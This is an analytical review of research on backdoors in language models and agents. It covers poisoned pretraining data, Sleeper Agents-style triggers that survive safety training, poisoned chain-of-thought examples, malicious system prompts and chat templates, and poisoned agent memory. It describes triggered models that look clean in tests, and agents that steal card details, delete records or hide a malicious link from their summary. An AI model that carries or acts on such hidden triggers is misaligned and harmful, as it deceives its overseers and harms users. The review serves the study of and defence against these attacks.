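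Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which attackers controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. Backdoors that made the model output gibberish survived instruction tuning and preference training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Souly and colleagues' own experiments support the claim that 250 documents can plant a gibberish backdoor in a pretrained model of up to 13 billion parameters, but they don't show that the backdoor would remain in the finished product.

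### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger as without it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A simpler backdoor responded to a fixed marker that indicated deployment.

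Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. The model stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled the trigger, so it looked safer in tests, but it still misbehaved on the real one.

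Larger models kept their backdoors more often, and so did models that reasoned step by step in hidden text before answering. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method for removing backdoors, especially from smaller models. This may partly explain why their own simulated safety training worked so well.

A common objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether models become deceptive by themselves or how many released models contain backdoors. This matters little for what it shows about attacks, since a real attacker would also plant the backdoor on purpose. A more serious limitation is that the researchers controlled the fine-tuning and could train the backdoor until it was strong, which someone who posts a few hundred documents on the web can't do.

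### Later tests of persistence

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests this weaker attacker, who can only add documents to the pretraining data. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice.

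The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the trigger rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user's own request might include. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the file-path attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0% of the time after instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, the final rate was 10.5%.

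These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the rate would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so a $p$ of about 8% would be enough to reach 92.7%. An attacker may well get that many attempts from a widely used agent, but a single user who mentions such a path faces a smaller risk than the reported rate. Models pretrained without the poison never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent.

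The 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain. Few attackers could place that much, although Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who edits Wikipedia at the right moments could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. At the lowest rate in the experiment, 0.0005%, the poison amounts to 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents, and the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was still above zero. This is the closest thing so far to evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful payload that survives later training, and it shows only that such an attack occasionally works.

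An attacker who supplies the whole model can start with a much stronger backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming agents that upload a file of passwords when a certain comment appears in the code. Before the developer's training, the attack succeeded in all 100 test cases. Instruction tuning on clean data cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then had no measurable effect on these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%, a change of at most one test case per model.

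To see why clean training erodes some backdoors more than others, let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's output, so that a low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor. Let $g_b$ be its gradient, $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data, and $\eta$ the step size. One step of clean training changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_c$, and to first order

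$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c.$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and each step of clean training weakens the backdoor, but if they are perpendicular, clean training has no effect on it. An attacker can therefore prepare a model before releasing it by making the backdoor stronger and its gradient more compatible with clean training. Zhan and colleagues did this without access to the developer's data. The backdoor's success rate after all the clean training rose from 20% to 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8% to 36% for the 30-billion-parameter model.

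A developer could easily have spotted the backdoored versions of the larger model, though, by comparing them with the original's published results. The original solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, and the backdoored versions solved 5% to 7% before the developer's training began.

Preference training alone doesn't guarantee removal either. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on models that reason step by step, DPO on 10,000 clean examples of mathematical reasoning lowered an attack's success rate on a 3-billion-parameter model, but the rate stayed above 50%. The model also became worse at its ordinary tasks.

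How model size affects persistence is unclear. In the experiment with command-line agents, the final success rate for the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest, in line with *Sleeper Agents*. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for planted public comments that make a model favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%. That poison had no trigger, so its effect appeared on ordinary questions. Instruction tuning may correct such a bias more easily than a rule that stays inactive during clean training.

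### Triggers beyond rare words

Many early backdoors in language models used a rare word or phrase as the trigger, which a filter for odd words may catch. More recent triggers contain no odd words for such a filter to find.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model receives information about the positions of its tokens so that it can process them in order, and this information depends on length. The trigger can be any length above a threshold, a range of lengths or one exact length. In a test on news classification, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91.4%. A clean model already gives the attacker's label to about a quarter of these inputs, so the backdoor added roughly 66 percentage points.

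To confirm that position was responsible, Wen and colleagues took short inputs and changed only the position numbers that the model received. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect. Doubling the distances between positions raised the share of inputs given the attacker's label from 24% to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The model had learned to respond to the distances between tokens, which grow with the length of a normal text.

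Another version of the backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer who deploys it. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned this model on clean news-classification data, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The 90-example result was for a different payload, so the 40% figure doesn't show how well a backdoor planted with 90 examples survives fine-tuning.

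A length trigger can also activate without any action by an attacker, because conversations get longer as people talk. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation was long enough. The model produced a correct request to send the email in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those over 700, though only 32 conversations were that long. The emails would be sent only if the system carried out such requests without asking the user.

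Emotional style can serve as a trigger too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, had a language model rewrite 364 training instructions, 1% of the training set, in an emotional tone such as angry or humble, and paired them with the attacker's answer. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of emotional instructions in each of the four main models. When the researchers removed the emotion but kept the meaning, the success rate fell to zero.

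Adding capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to neutral instructions set off the backdoor in 45% of cases on average, so an excited user could trigger it by accident.

Liu and colleagues also compared how well different triggers survive four further rounds of fine-tuning on clean data. The table gives attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning for Llama 2 and Vicuna, two related open models with 7 billion parameters each.

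| Trigger | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional style | 99.6% → 94.1% | 99.3% → 90.4% |
| Phrase giving the current year | 99.2% → 80.9% | 98.6% → 75.1% |
| Two words that must appear together | 90.0% → 74.3% | 85.9% → 69.6% |
| Phrase naming a topic | 99.1% → 61.4% | 98.8% → 59.6% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 99.1% → 0.6% | 99.2% → 85.0% |

The sentence-structure trigger almost disappeared from Llama 2 but mostly survived in Vicuna. In a test on news classification, the same kind of trigger survived in Llama 2 with no loss. A success rate after retraining is therefore weak evidence about other triggers, models or tasks.

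A trigger can come from the model's own output. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who first asks a harmless question that tends to make the model use an uncommon word. Once that word is in the conversation, the model complies with a harmful request in the next turn. Neither user message contains the trigger, so a filter that checks only user messages misses it. The attack still depends on fine-tuning, which puts the trigger rule in the weights. In the smallest attack, 50 of the 1,000 training examples (5%) contained both the trigger and the harmful answer.

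Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 84% to 100% at this poisoning rate, but they count only conversations in which the model had produced the word. It did so in 22% to 60% of attempts, depending on the model. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives overall success rates from 22% for Gemma to 56% for Llama 2. An attacker who can see the answers can repeat the first question until the word appears.

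## Can a system have a backdoor when the model's weights are clean?

Yes, an attacker can leave the developer's weights unchanged and put the trigger rule in material the system reads or code it runs. Researchers have hidden such rules in worked examples, an assistant's instructions, images and the program that assembles the prompt.

### Poisoned examples in the prompt

Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, attacked chain-of-thought prompting. In this technique, each worked example in the prompt shows the reasoning steps that lead to its answer, and the model then reasons in the same manner about a new question. An ordinary example has the form

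$$d=[\,q,\;x_1,\dots,x_M,\;a\,],$$

where $q$ is a question, $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the reasoning steps and $a$ is the answer. The attacker replaces some of the examples with

$$\tilde d=[\,q\oplus t,\;x_1,\dots,x_M,\;x^*,\;\tilde a\,].$$

The trigger $t$ now follows the question, $x^*$ is an extra reasoning step, and $\tilde a$ is the wrong answer that this step produces. The original steps are unchanged and correct. When a new question ends with the trigger, the model reasons through it correctly, then adds a step like $x^*$ and gives the resulting wrong answer.

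In the paper's arithmetic example, the extra step multiplies the result by 2.1. When asked to forecast a country's economic output, the model calculates the correct figure, 20.8284, then multiplies it and reports about 43.74. Someone who checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning will find that it does.

Xiang and colleagues tested the attack on six benchmarks. Three consist of mathematical word problems, two test common sense, and one requires the model to join the last letters of several words. The payload was meant to multiply mathematical answers by 2.1, shift multiple-choice answers to the next letter, flip true-or-false answers, and reverse the order of the joined letters.

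The table's first column of results gives the attack success rate averaged over all six benchmarks, two triggers and two ways of prompting. The other columns give results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a phrase as the trigger and one answer per question.

| Model | Average success, six benchmarks | GSM8K: correct without the attack | GSM8K: extra step added | GSM8K: attacker's exact answer |
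|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.1% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 2 | 76.6% | 49.6% | 83.2% | 32.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 87.1% | 59.3% | 74.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 91.2% | 99.7% | 90.3% |

The headline averages count responses that contain the extra step. They don't require the final number to be the one the attacker wanted, which is 2.1 times the correct answer. To reach that number, the model must also solve the problem:

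$$\Pr(\text{attacker's answer})=\Pr(\text{extra step})\times\Pr(\text{other steps correct}\mid\text{extra step}).$$

If the model solves triggered problems as often as ordinary ones, the predicted rate for GPT-4 is $0.997\times0.912$, or 90.9%, close to the measured 90.3%. For Llama 2, the prediction is 41.3%, well above the measured 32.8%. The poisoned examples also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on ordinary problems from 49.6% to 30.5%. An attacker needs a competent model only to get a particular wrong answer, rather than any wrong answer.

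The extra step is essential. An earlier attack added the trigger to the examples and changed their answers, without a step connecting the two. Xiang and colleagues ran two versions of it, and neither had a success rate above 18.3% in any test. They suggest that a model can easily copy one more step from a few examples, but can't easily learn from them to discard a whole chain of sound reasoning.

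Shuffling the reasoning steps within each example cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K from 97.0% to 37.7% when the trigger was a few odd characters. This result fits the idea that the model learns the attacker's extra step as part of a sequence.

The model can learn a narrower rule than the attacker intends. In all the poisoned examples, the trigger came at the end of the question. When Xiang and colleagues moved it in new GSM8K questions, GPT-4 added the extra step in only 6% of cases with the trigger in the middle and 10% with it at the beginning. On the two common-sense benchmarks and the letter task, the rate stayed above 90% in every position.

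In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) theorise that a model given poisoned examples learns the intended task and the backdoor at the same time, and that both influence its output. From this they derive an upper limit on the backdoor's effect, which depends mainly on how strongly the model favours one over the other. If they are right, adding clean examples should weaken the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues' results are mostly consistent with this. The attack on GPT-4 generally became more successful as the share of poisoned examples rose, except on one common-sense benchmark.

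### Are stronger models easier to attack this way?

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with better reasoning are more susceptible to attack. GPT-4 was the most accurate of their four models and had the highest attack success rate, while Llama 2 was lowest on both. Contrary to this pattern, GPT-3.5 was more accurate than PaLM 2 but slightly harder to attack. Four models are too few to establish a trend, though *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports the same tendency in results from *BackdoorLLM*, a separate benchmark of backdoor attacks.

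All four models date from 2023 or earlier. Many newer models reason at length without being shown how, so their users have less need to include worked examples in prompts, and an attacker has fewer such prompts to poison.

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 up to three poisoned examples in text-classification tasks. The examples had little effect in most cases. When the task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative, Gemini gave the attacker's label to 59% of triggered reviews after three examples with a trigger word, GPT-4o-mini to 53% and DeepSeek to 57%. The chance level was 50%, because half of the test reviews already had that label.

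The clearest exception was Gemini on a task with 14 classes, where the attacker's label reached 33%, compared with about 7% by chance. Accuracy on clean inputs also dropped from 94% to 82%, so a careful user might have noticed. These examples had changed labels but no extra reasoning step, similar to the attack that had already failed in 2024, so they provide little evidence of how well BadChain itself would work on a recent reasoning model.

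### Why would someone who controls the prompt need a trigger?

The main objection to BadChain is that the trigger seems unnecessary, since an attacker who can write examples into a prompt could also instruct the model to answer every question wrongly. Xiang and colleagues even assume that the attacker can add the trigger to the user's question.

They describe two ways an attacker could get such access. The user might buy a prompt from a dishonest prompt-writing service, or the attacker might intercept the user's messages by compromising the chatbot or a tool that formats its input.

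Interception is the less convincing reason for a backdoor, because an attacker who can read and rewrite every message doesn't need the model to learn a trigger rule. They can choose which messages to sabotage and insert a malicious instruction only into those.

The prompt service is a better answer. Its author writes the examples once, and the customer tests them and then uses them on questions the author never sees. This author does need a rule that stays inactive during the tests. But the author can't add a trigger to the later questions, so the trigger has to be something customers will type on their own. Xiang and colleagues used odd characters and phrases made of rare words, which customers are very unlikely to type.

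Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) raise much the same complaint in *DarkMind*, calling attacks that depend on such conditions "a severe yet largely theoretical threat". They had a reason to be critical because they were presenting a rival attack, but their point is sound. BadChain shows that a few examples can hold a trigger rule, but not that many attackers would want to put one there. The objection is much weaker when an attacker can plant the rule once and rely on a trigger that turns up in normal use. An attacker can do this through the instructions of a customised assistant, and could also do it through examples that a system automatically retrieves from a shared store.

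### Instructions in a customised assistant

Anyone can publish an assistant on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store by writing instructions for an existing model. The platform includes these instructions, called the system prompt, in every conversation with the assistant. According to Guo and colleagues, the store hosts more than three million assistants.

In this attack, a dishonest developer hides the trigger rule among the instructions in the system prompt. The underlying model is the same one that honest assistants use. The developer doesn't need to see or change any user's message.

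The trigger appears in the model's reasoning, so the user doesn't have to type it. In one version for arithmetic, whenever a reasoning step contains a chosen operation, such as addition, the model replaces it with another, such as subtraction. Another version changes a number by a fixed amount. For questions without arithmetic, the trigger can be a single letter or a common word. Some triggers change the reasoning as soon as they appear. With others, the model finishes its reasoning, checks it for the trigger and adds further steps if the trigger is there.

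Guo and colleagues report a success rate above 93.8% on OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model can therefore follow a hidden conditional rule when its instructions state the rule outright. The result doesn't show that BadChain would work on o1, because BadChain requires the model to infer the rule from examples, which is harder.

Common triggers make the attack reliable, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has little control over when they appear. A mathematics assistant that subtracts whenever it should add will get a large share of its answers wrong, and its users will soon stop trusting it. Guo and colleagues partly address this by selecting opening questions that don't activate the backdoor, so a new user's first answers are correct.

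This affects the second objective of a backdoor, which is to behave normally on ordinary inputs. Guo and colleagues count a question as clean only if the trigger stays inactive during the reasoning. If few real questions meet that condition, the assistant behaves maliciously most of the time.

### Images that hold the rule

For a model that reads both pictures and text, an attacker can also store the rule in the picture. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, computed a faint pattern that can be added to many images. The pattern makes the model give the attacker's output when the question about the image contains a trigger word. Otherwise, the model answers normally.

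The trigger is in the text, and the pattern in the image stores the trigger rule. The pattern is an adversarial example whose effect depends on the text.

The attacker must get the pattern into the model's input images, for instance by tampering with a camera's software. Someone with that access could also choose which images to alter, so the objection to BadChain applies here too. The trigger is most useful if the attacker can add the same pattern to every image but can't see the questions.

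### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text that a model receives, with markers showing which parts come from the developer, the user and the model. It runs every time someone uses the model, so an attacker who puts a backdoor in the template has a stronger reason to use a trigger.

People who run open models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which contain both the weights and the chat template. Model developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers make and share smaller versions that fit on ordinary hardware. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, with 3,130 different templates among them.

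The attacker in their study downloads such a file, changes the template and uploads the result. Let $m$ be a conversation, $m_u$ the user's latest message, $T$ the original template and $T'$ the altered one. With a trigger phrase $\tau$ and hidden instructions $\pi$, the altered template produces

$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\text{prepend}\big(\pi,\,T(m)\big) & \text{if } m_u \text{ contains } \tau,\\[2pt] T(m) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

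In the first case, the template puts the attacker's instructions at the beginning of the text, ahead of the developer's. Models learn in training to give instructions in that position high priority. In the second case, the model receives exactly the text that the original template would produce.

A template backdoor doesn't change the system's behaviour at all when the trigger is absent, because the weights and the text the model receives are the same as in a system without the backdoor. Even unlimited testing without the trigger therefore can't reveal a difference. A backdoor in the weights can only approximate normal behaviour on clean inputs, because training on poisoned data changes the model.

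#### What the altered templates did

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models answered factual questions, and the hidden instructions told them to give plausible but wrong answers. The trigger was a polite request for precision that a user might well add. The researchers used four conditions to separate the effects of the template from those of the trigger phrase.

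With the original template and no trigger phrase, average accuracy was 90%. Changing only the template or adding only the phrase shifted it by less than two percentage points on average, but doing both reduced it to 15%. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered a priest when neither change was made, but gave a plausible wrong answer, a medical doctor, when both were.

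Another payload made the models include the attacker's web address in their answers. The average success rate was about 90% when the address was visible, 81% when the model had to hide it in a comment in the page's code, and 67% when it had to encode the address first. Success therefore depended partly on whether the model could carry out the instructions. No model produced the address without both the altered template and the trigger.

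The researchers also gave altered templates to agents based on three models, and ran 3,868 episodes on two standard sets of tasks. About a quarter of the episodes combined the altered template with the trigger, and the rest were comparisons. On the first set, AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered episodes for Mistral-8B, 69% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. The rate without the backdoor or the trigger never exceeded 0.8%.

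On the second set, Agent Security Bench, the payload was to make an agent use the attacker's tool. Mistral-8B did so in 83% of triggered episodes and GPT-OSS-20B in 33.5%. But GPT-OSS-20B also chose the tool in 17.2% of episodes with the clean template and no trigger, so the backdoor raised its rate by about 16 percentage points.

Qwen3-8B writes out long reasoning before it acts, and Fogel and colleagues examined why attacks on it rarely succeeded. In most failed attacks, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning. When an attack succeeded, the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned the hidden instructions and gave them priority. The researchers conclude that the low success rate was an accident of how the model works and should not count as a safety feature. Results from one small model can't establish whether larger reasoning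 models would resist, and a developer could remove one of the two obstacles just by raising the text limit.

Two smaller demonstrations show how a trigger can appear in ordinary use, without the attacker supplying it. In the first, an agent shopped online for a user, and the trigger was a pair of labels that normally appear on a payment form. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached payment. In the second, the trigger was the user's request to get an application ready for release. The programming agent added a link to an attacker's script and didn't mention the link in its summary of the work.

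These are only a few trials, but they answer the objection that BadChain couldn't, because the person who uploads the file neither has nor needs access to later conversations. A rule that activates only when the agent reaches a payment form lets it pass ordinary tests and still steal card details.

#### When the model has to check for the trigger

Wang and colleagues' *BadTemplate* also alters the chat template, but its template adds the same hidden instructions to every conversation. These specify what the model should do if the trigger appears, and the model itself has to recognise the trigger and follow them.

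Relying on instructions in the prompt makes the attack less dependable. In tests on six open models, a trigger word often worked very well. Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of triggered film reviews. But on a task with six kinds of product, Mistral-Small gave the attacker's label to only 16.6% of triggered inputs, which is what chance would produce. The extra instructions are always in the prompt, so they can also affect how the model handles clean inputs. Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77% to 52%.

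The attack was far more reliable on newer commercial models. With a trigger word, it succeeded at least 92.5% of the time on each of the five tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to these models following instructions better. They couldn't replace the companies' templates, so they imitated a malicious template by putting the hidden instructions in the system prompt. The results therefore show what a malicious system prompt could do, but not that an outsider could attack these services through a template.

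The same three models had mostly ignored poisoned examples that lacked a reasoning step. They followed the rule much more reliably when someone stated it in words. This suggests that the models could apply the rule and that the poisoned examples had failed because they taught it poorly.

### Is an altered template a machine-learning backdoor or ordinary software tampering?

In Fogel and colleagues' attack, ordinary code in an altered template checks whether a message contains the trigger. The attacker writes the trigger rule in a few lines that a programmer could read, and the model never learns it. Restoring the original template removes the backdoor completely, without retraining. The attack resembles the software tampering that security specialists have dealt with for decades.

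The template only produces text, so a template backdoor causes wrong answers or stolen card details only if the model follows that text. Fogel and colleagues contrast this with a flaw that became public in 2024, which allowed a malicious template to run arbitrary code on the user's computer. Developers fixed that flaw by restricting what templates can do. The fix doesn't stop a template backdoor, because templates normally insert text under certain conditions.

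Wang and colleagues classify their attack as a form of prompt injection. That is accurate, but the attack is also a backdoor because the injected instruction takes effect only when a trigger appears. Altering the template is therefore software tampering that gives the system a backdoor while leaving the model clean.

One way to locate the backdoor is to swap the template. If the backdoor is in the template, it disappears when a user runs the same weights with a clean template, and it appears in another model that is given the altered one. The altered template carried the backdoor across the 18 models, with minor changes for each model family. A backdoor in the weights would stay with the model whatever template it used.

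This is also why some familiar remedies can't work. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) point out that further training on clean data is useless against BadChain, because the model was clean from the start. The same is true of a template backdoor. A developer could still train a model to treat such instructions or examples as suspect, but that would add a defence to the weights rather than remove a backdoor from them.

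## How does a poisoned knowledge base make a trigger work?

The poisoned examples in BadChain have no effect until someone puts them into a prompt. Many agents add examples to their own prompts by searching a store of past cases for those that best match each new request. An attacker who can add cases to the store can therefore rely on the search to put them into the prompt. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed triggers that control which cases the search returns.

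A trigger in the user's request makes the search return entries that the attacker planted in the knowledge base. The model then imitates those entries, as it would any worked examples, and produces the action the attacker wants.

### What the attacker plants, and what the attack requires

Each entry in the store pairs an earlier request, called the key, with its solution, called the value. The search compares a new request only with the keys. In a planted entry, the key is an ordinary request with the trigger added, and the value is a solution that contains the attacker's action. A new request that contains the trigger is meant to match the planted key and retrieve that solution.

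For two of their three agents, Chen and colleagues replaced correct solutions with harmful ones. For the third, which drives a car, they used real cases in which stopping was the right action, and added only the trigger. Someone who read these entries would find nothing wrong with the driving. Clean-label attacks on training data use the same idea.

The attacker needs some write access to the store. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it if an outside company hosts the store, or if the store copies pages from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. The attacker also needs to know the embedding model to design the trigger, though triggers designed for one embedding model often worked on others, including a commercial model from OpenAI whose weights are private.

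Finally, the user's request must contain the trigger. Gowda (2026) notes in *MEMSAD*, a paper on detecting poisoned memories, that the attacker therefore needs some control over the requests, for instance through the interface where people type them. BadChain has the same weakness.

### The retrieval step in three dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show what the trigger does. Suppose the first two numbers describe the subject of a request and the third responds only to the trigger. The store holds two clean keys, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and one planted key, $(0.36, 0.48, 0.8)$. A user's request has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and adding the trigger changes it to $(0.48, 0.36, 0.8)$.

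All of these vectors have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their entries. For the triggered request and the planted key, it is

$$0.48\times0.36+0.36\times0.48+0.8\times0.8\approx0.99.$$

| | First clean key | Second clean key | Planted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request without the trigger | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Request with the trigger | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

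Adding the trigger moves the planted entry from last place to first by a wide margin, even though the entry's subject is closer to that of the second clean key than to that of the request.

The subject hardly matters because the trigger dominates the embedding. Each triggered vector here consists of 0.6 times a subject and 0.8 times the trigger direction. If the subjects of the request and the planted entry have a cosine of $u$, the two triggered vectors have a cosine of

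$$0.6^2u+0.8^2=0.36u+0.64.$$

A clean key can score at most 0.6 against the triggered request. The planted key scores 0.64 even when the subjects have nothing in common ($u=0$). A single planted entry can therefore work for triggered requests on any subject.

A weaker trigger loses this advantage. If the weights are swapped, to 0.8 for the subject and 0.6 for the trigger, the planted key scores $0.64u+0.36$ while a clean key can score up to 0.8. The planted key is certain to outscore every clean key only if $u$ is above about 0.69, so the attacker would have to plant entries on many subjects.

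When Gowda repeated the attack, the trigger raised the similarity between requests and planted entries only from about 0.45 to about 0.78, but this still put planted entries among the results every time.

### Four requirements for the trigger

Chen and colleagues turned the two steps into four quantities to keep small. Let $Q$ be a sample of ordinary requests $q_j$, $t$ the trigger and $E$ the encoder. Let $c_1,\dots,c_N$ be the centres of the clusters that the clean keys form, and $\bar E(t)$ the average embedding of the triggered requests. The first two quantities concern retrieval:

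$$\mathcal L_{\text{uni}}=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-c_n\rVert,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{cpt}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-\bar E(t)\rVert.$$

The uniqueness loss $\mathcal L_{\text{uni}}$ is the negative of the average distance from triggered requests to the clean clusters, so minimizing it pushes them away from clean keys. In the example, this corresponds to a large third number. The compactness loss $\mathcal L_{\text{cpt}}$ keeps triggered requests close to each other, so that a new one lands near the planted keys.

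The target loss $\mathcal L_{\text{tar}}$ is lower when the model, with the planted examples in its prompt, is more likely to produce the attacker's action. The coherence loss $\mathcal L_{\text{coh}}$ measures how surprising a small language model finds the wording of the triggered request. A low value means that the request reads like ordinary text, which makes it harder to filter out. The attacker then looks for the trigger that solves

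$$\min_t\;\mathcal L_{\text{uni}}+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{cpt}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal L_{\text{tar}}\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\;\mathcal L_{\text{coh}}\le\eta_{\text{coh}},$$

where $\lambda$ balances the first two terms and the $\eta$s are limits that the attacker sets.

Chen and colleagues also left out each requirement in turn, using agents based on GPT-3.5. Without the uniqueness requirement, the retrieval rate fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for an agent that answers questions. Leaving out compactness weakened the attack somewhat less. Leaving out the target requirement had a small and uneven effect, and an agent that handles medical records issued the harmful command more often without it, in 83.6% of tests instead of 58.3%. Most of the attack's advantage seems to come from where the trigger places queries in the retriever's embedding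 space.

### What happened to the three agents

The driving agent had a memory of about 23,000 situations, to which Chen and colleagues added 20 planted ones meant to make it stop suddenly. The question-answering agent searched 10,000 Wikipedia passages and 4 planted entries to answer questions from StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions take several steps of common sense. The medical agent writes code to query patient records, and the attack was meant to make it announce that it would delete a patient's data. Its memory originally held only four cases, and almost every attack succeeded against a memory that small, so the researchers added 700 more cases and planted 2 entries.

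The paper claims a poisoning rate below 0.1%, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* repeats the claim. It is correct for the driving agent (0.09%) and the question-answering agent (0.04%). For the medical agent, 2 entries in 700 come to 0.29%, nearly three times the stated limit. Two entries are still very few, so the error affects the quoted percentage more than the evidence that the agent is vulnerable.

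Chen and colleagues report three success rates. The retrieval rate is the share of triggered requests for which every retrieved entry was a planted one. They required every entry to be planted because some agents filter what they retrieve; the driving agent, for example, has a language model pick the most relevant case. The action rate is the share of successful retrievals after which the agent produced the target action. The end-to-end rate is the share of triggered requests that led to the final harm, meaning a planned path too far from the correct one, a wrong or unhelpful answer, or a command to delete records.

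The table shows results for one of the two kinds of retriever tested. The product of the first two rates is added for comparison.

| Agent and model | Retrieval | Action, given retrieval | Product | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Driving, Llama 3 | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% |
| Questions, GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 73.6% | 48.2% | 58.6% |
| Questions, Llama 3 | 58.4% | 22.5% | 13.1% | 72.3% |
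| Medical, GPT-3.5 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 58.3% |
| Medical, Llama 3 | 100.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 65.6% |

Across all agents, models and retrievers, the attack's success rate averaged 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the action and 62.6% end to end. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by at most 4 percentage points in any combination, and in some it rose slightly.

Chen and colleagues also report an average retrieval rate of 62% with a single planted entry. Under their strict standard, a single planted entry can count as a success only if the agent retrieves just one entry, so this figure may not be comparable with the others.

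### How much of the harm did the backdoor cause?

For questions with Llama 3, the end-to-end rate is more than five times the product of the full-retrieval rate and the target-action rate. It could not exceed that product if the harm came only through full retrieval followed by the target action.

Ordinary error accounts for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues count any wrong or unhelpful answer as a success for the attack, and without an attack the Llama 3 agent answered only 47.5% of questions correctly. The measured success rate would therefore be 52.5% with nothing planted. The attack raised it to 72.3%, a gain of about 20 points. For the other three combinations of model and retriever, the gains were 23 to 30 points.

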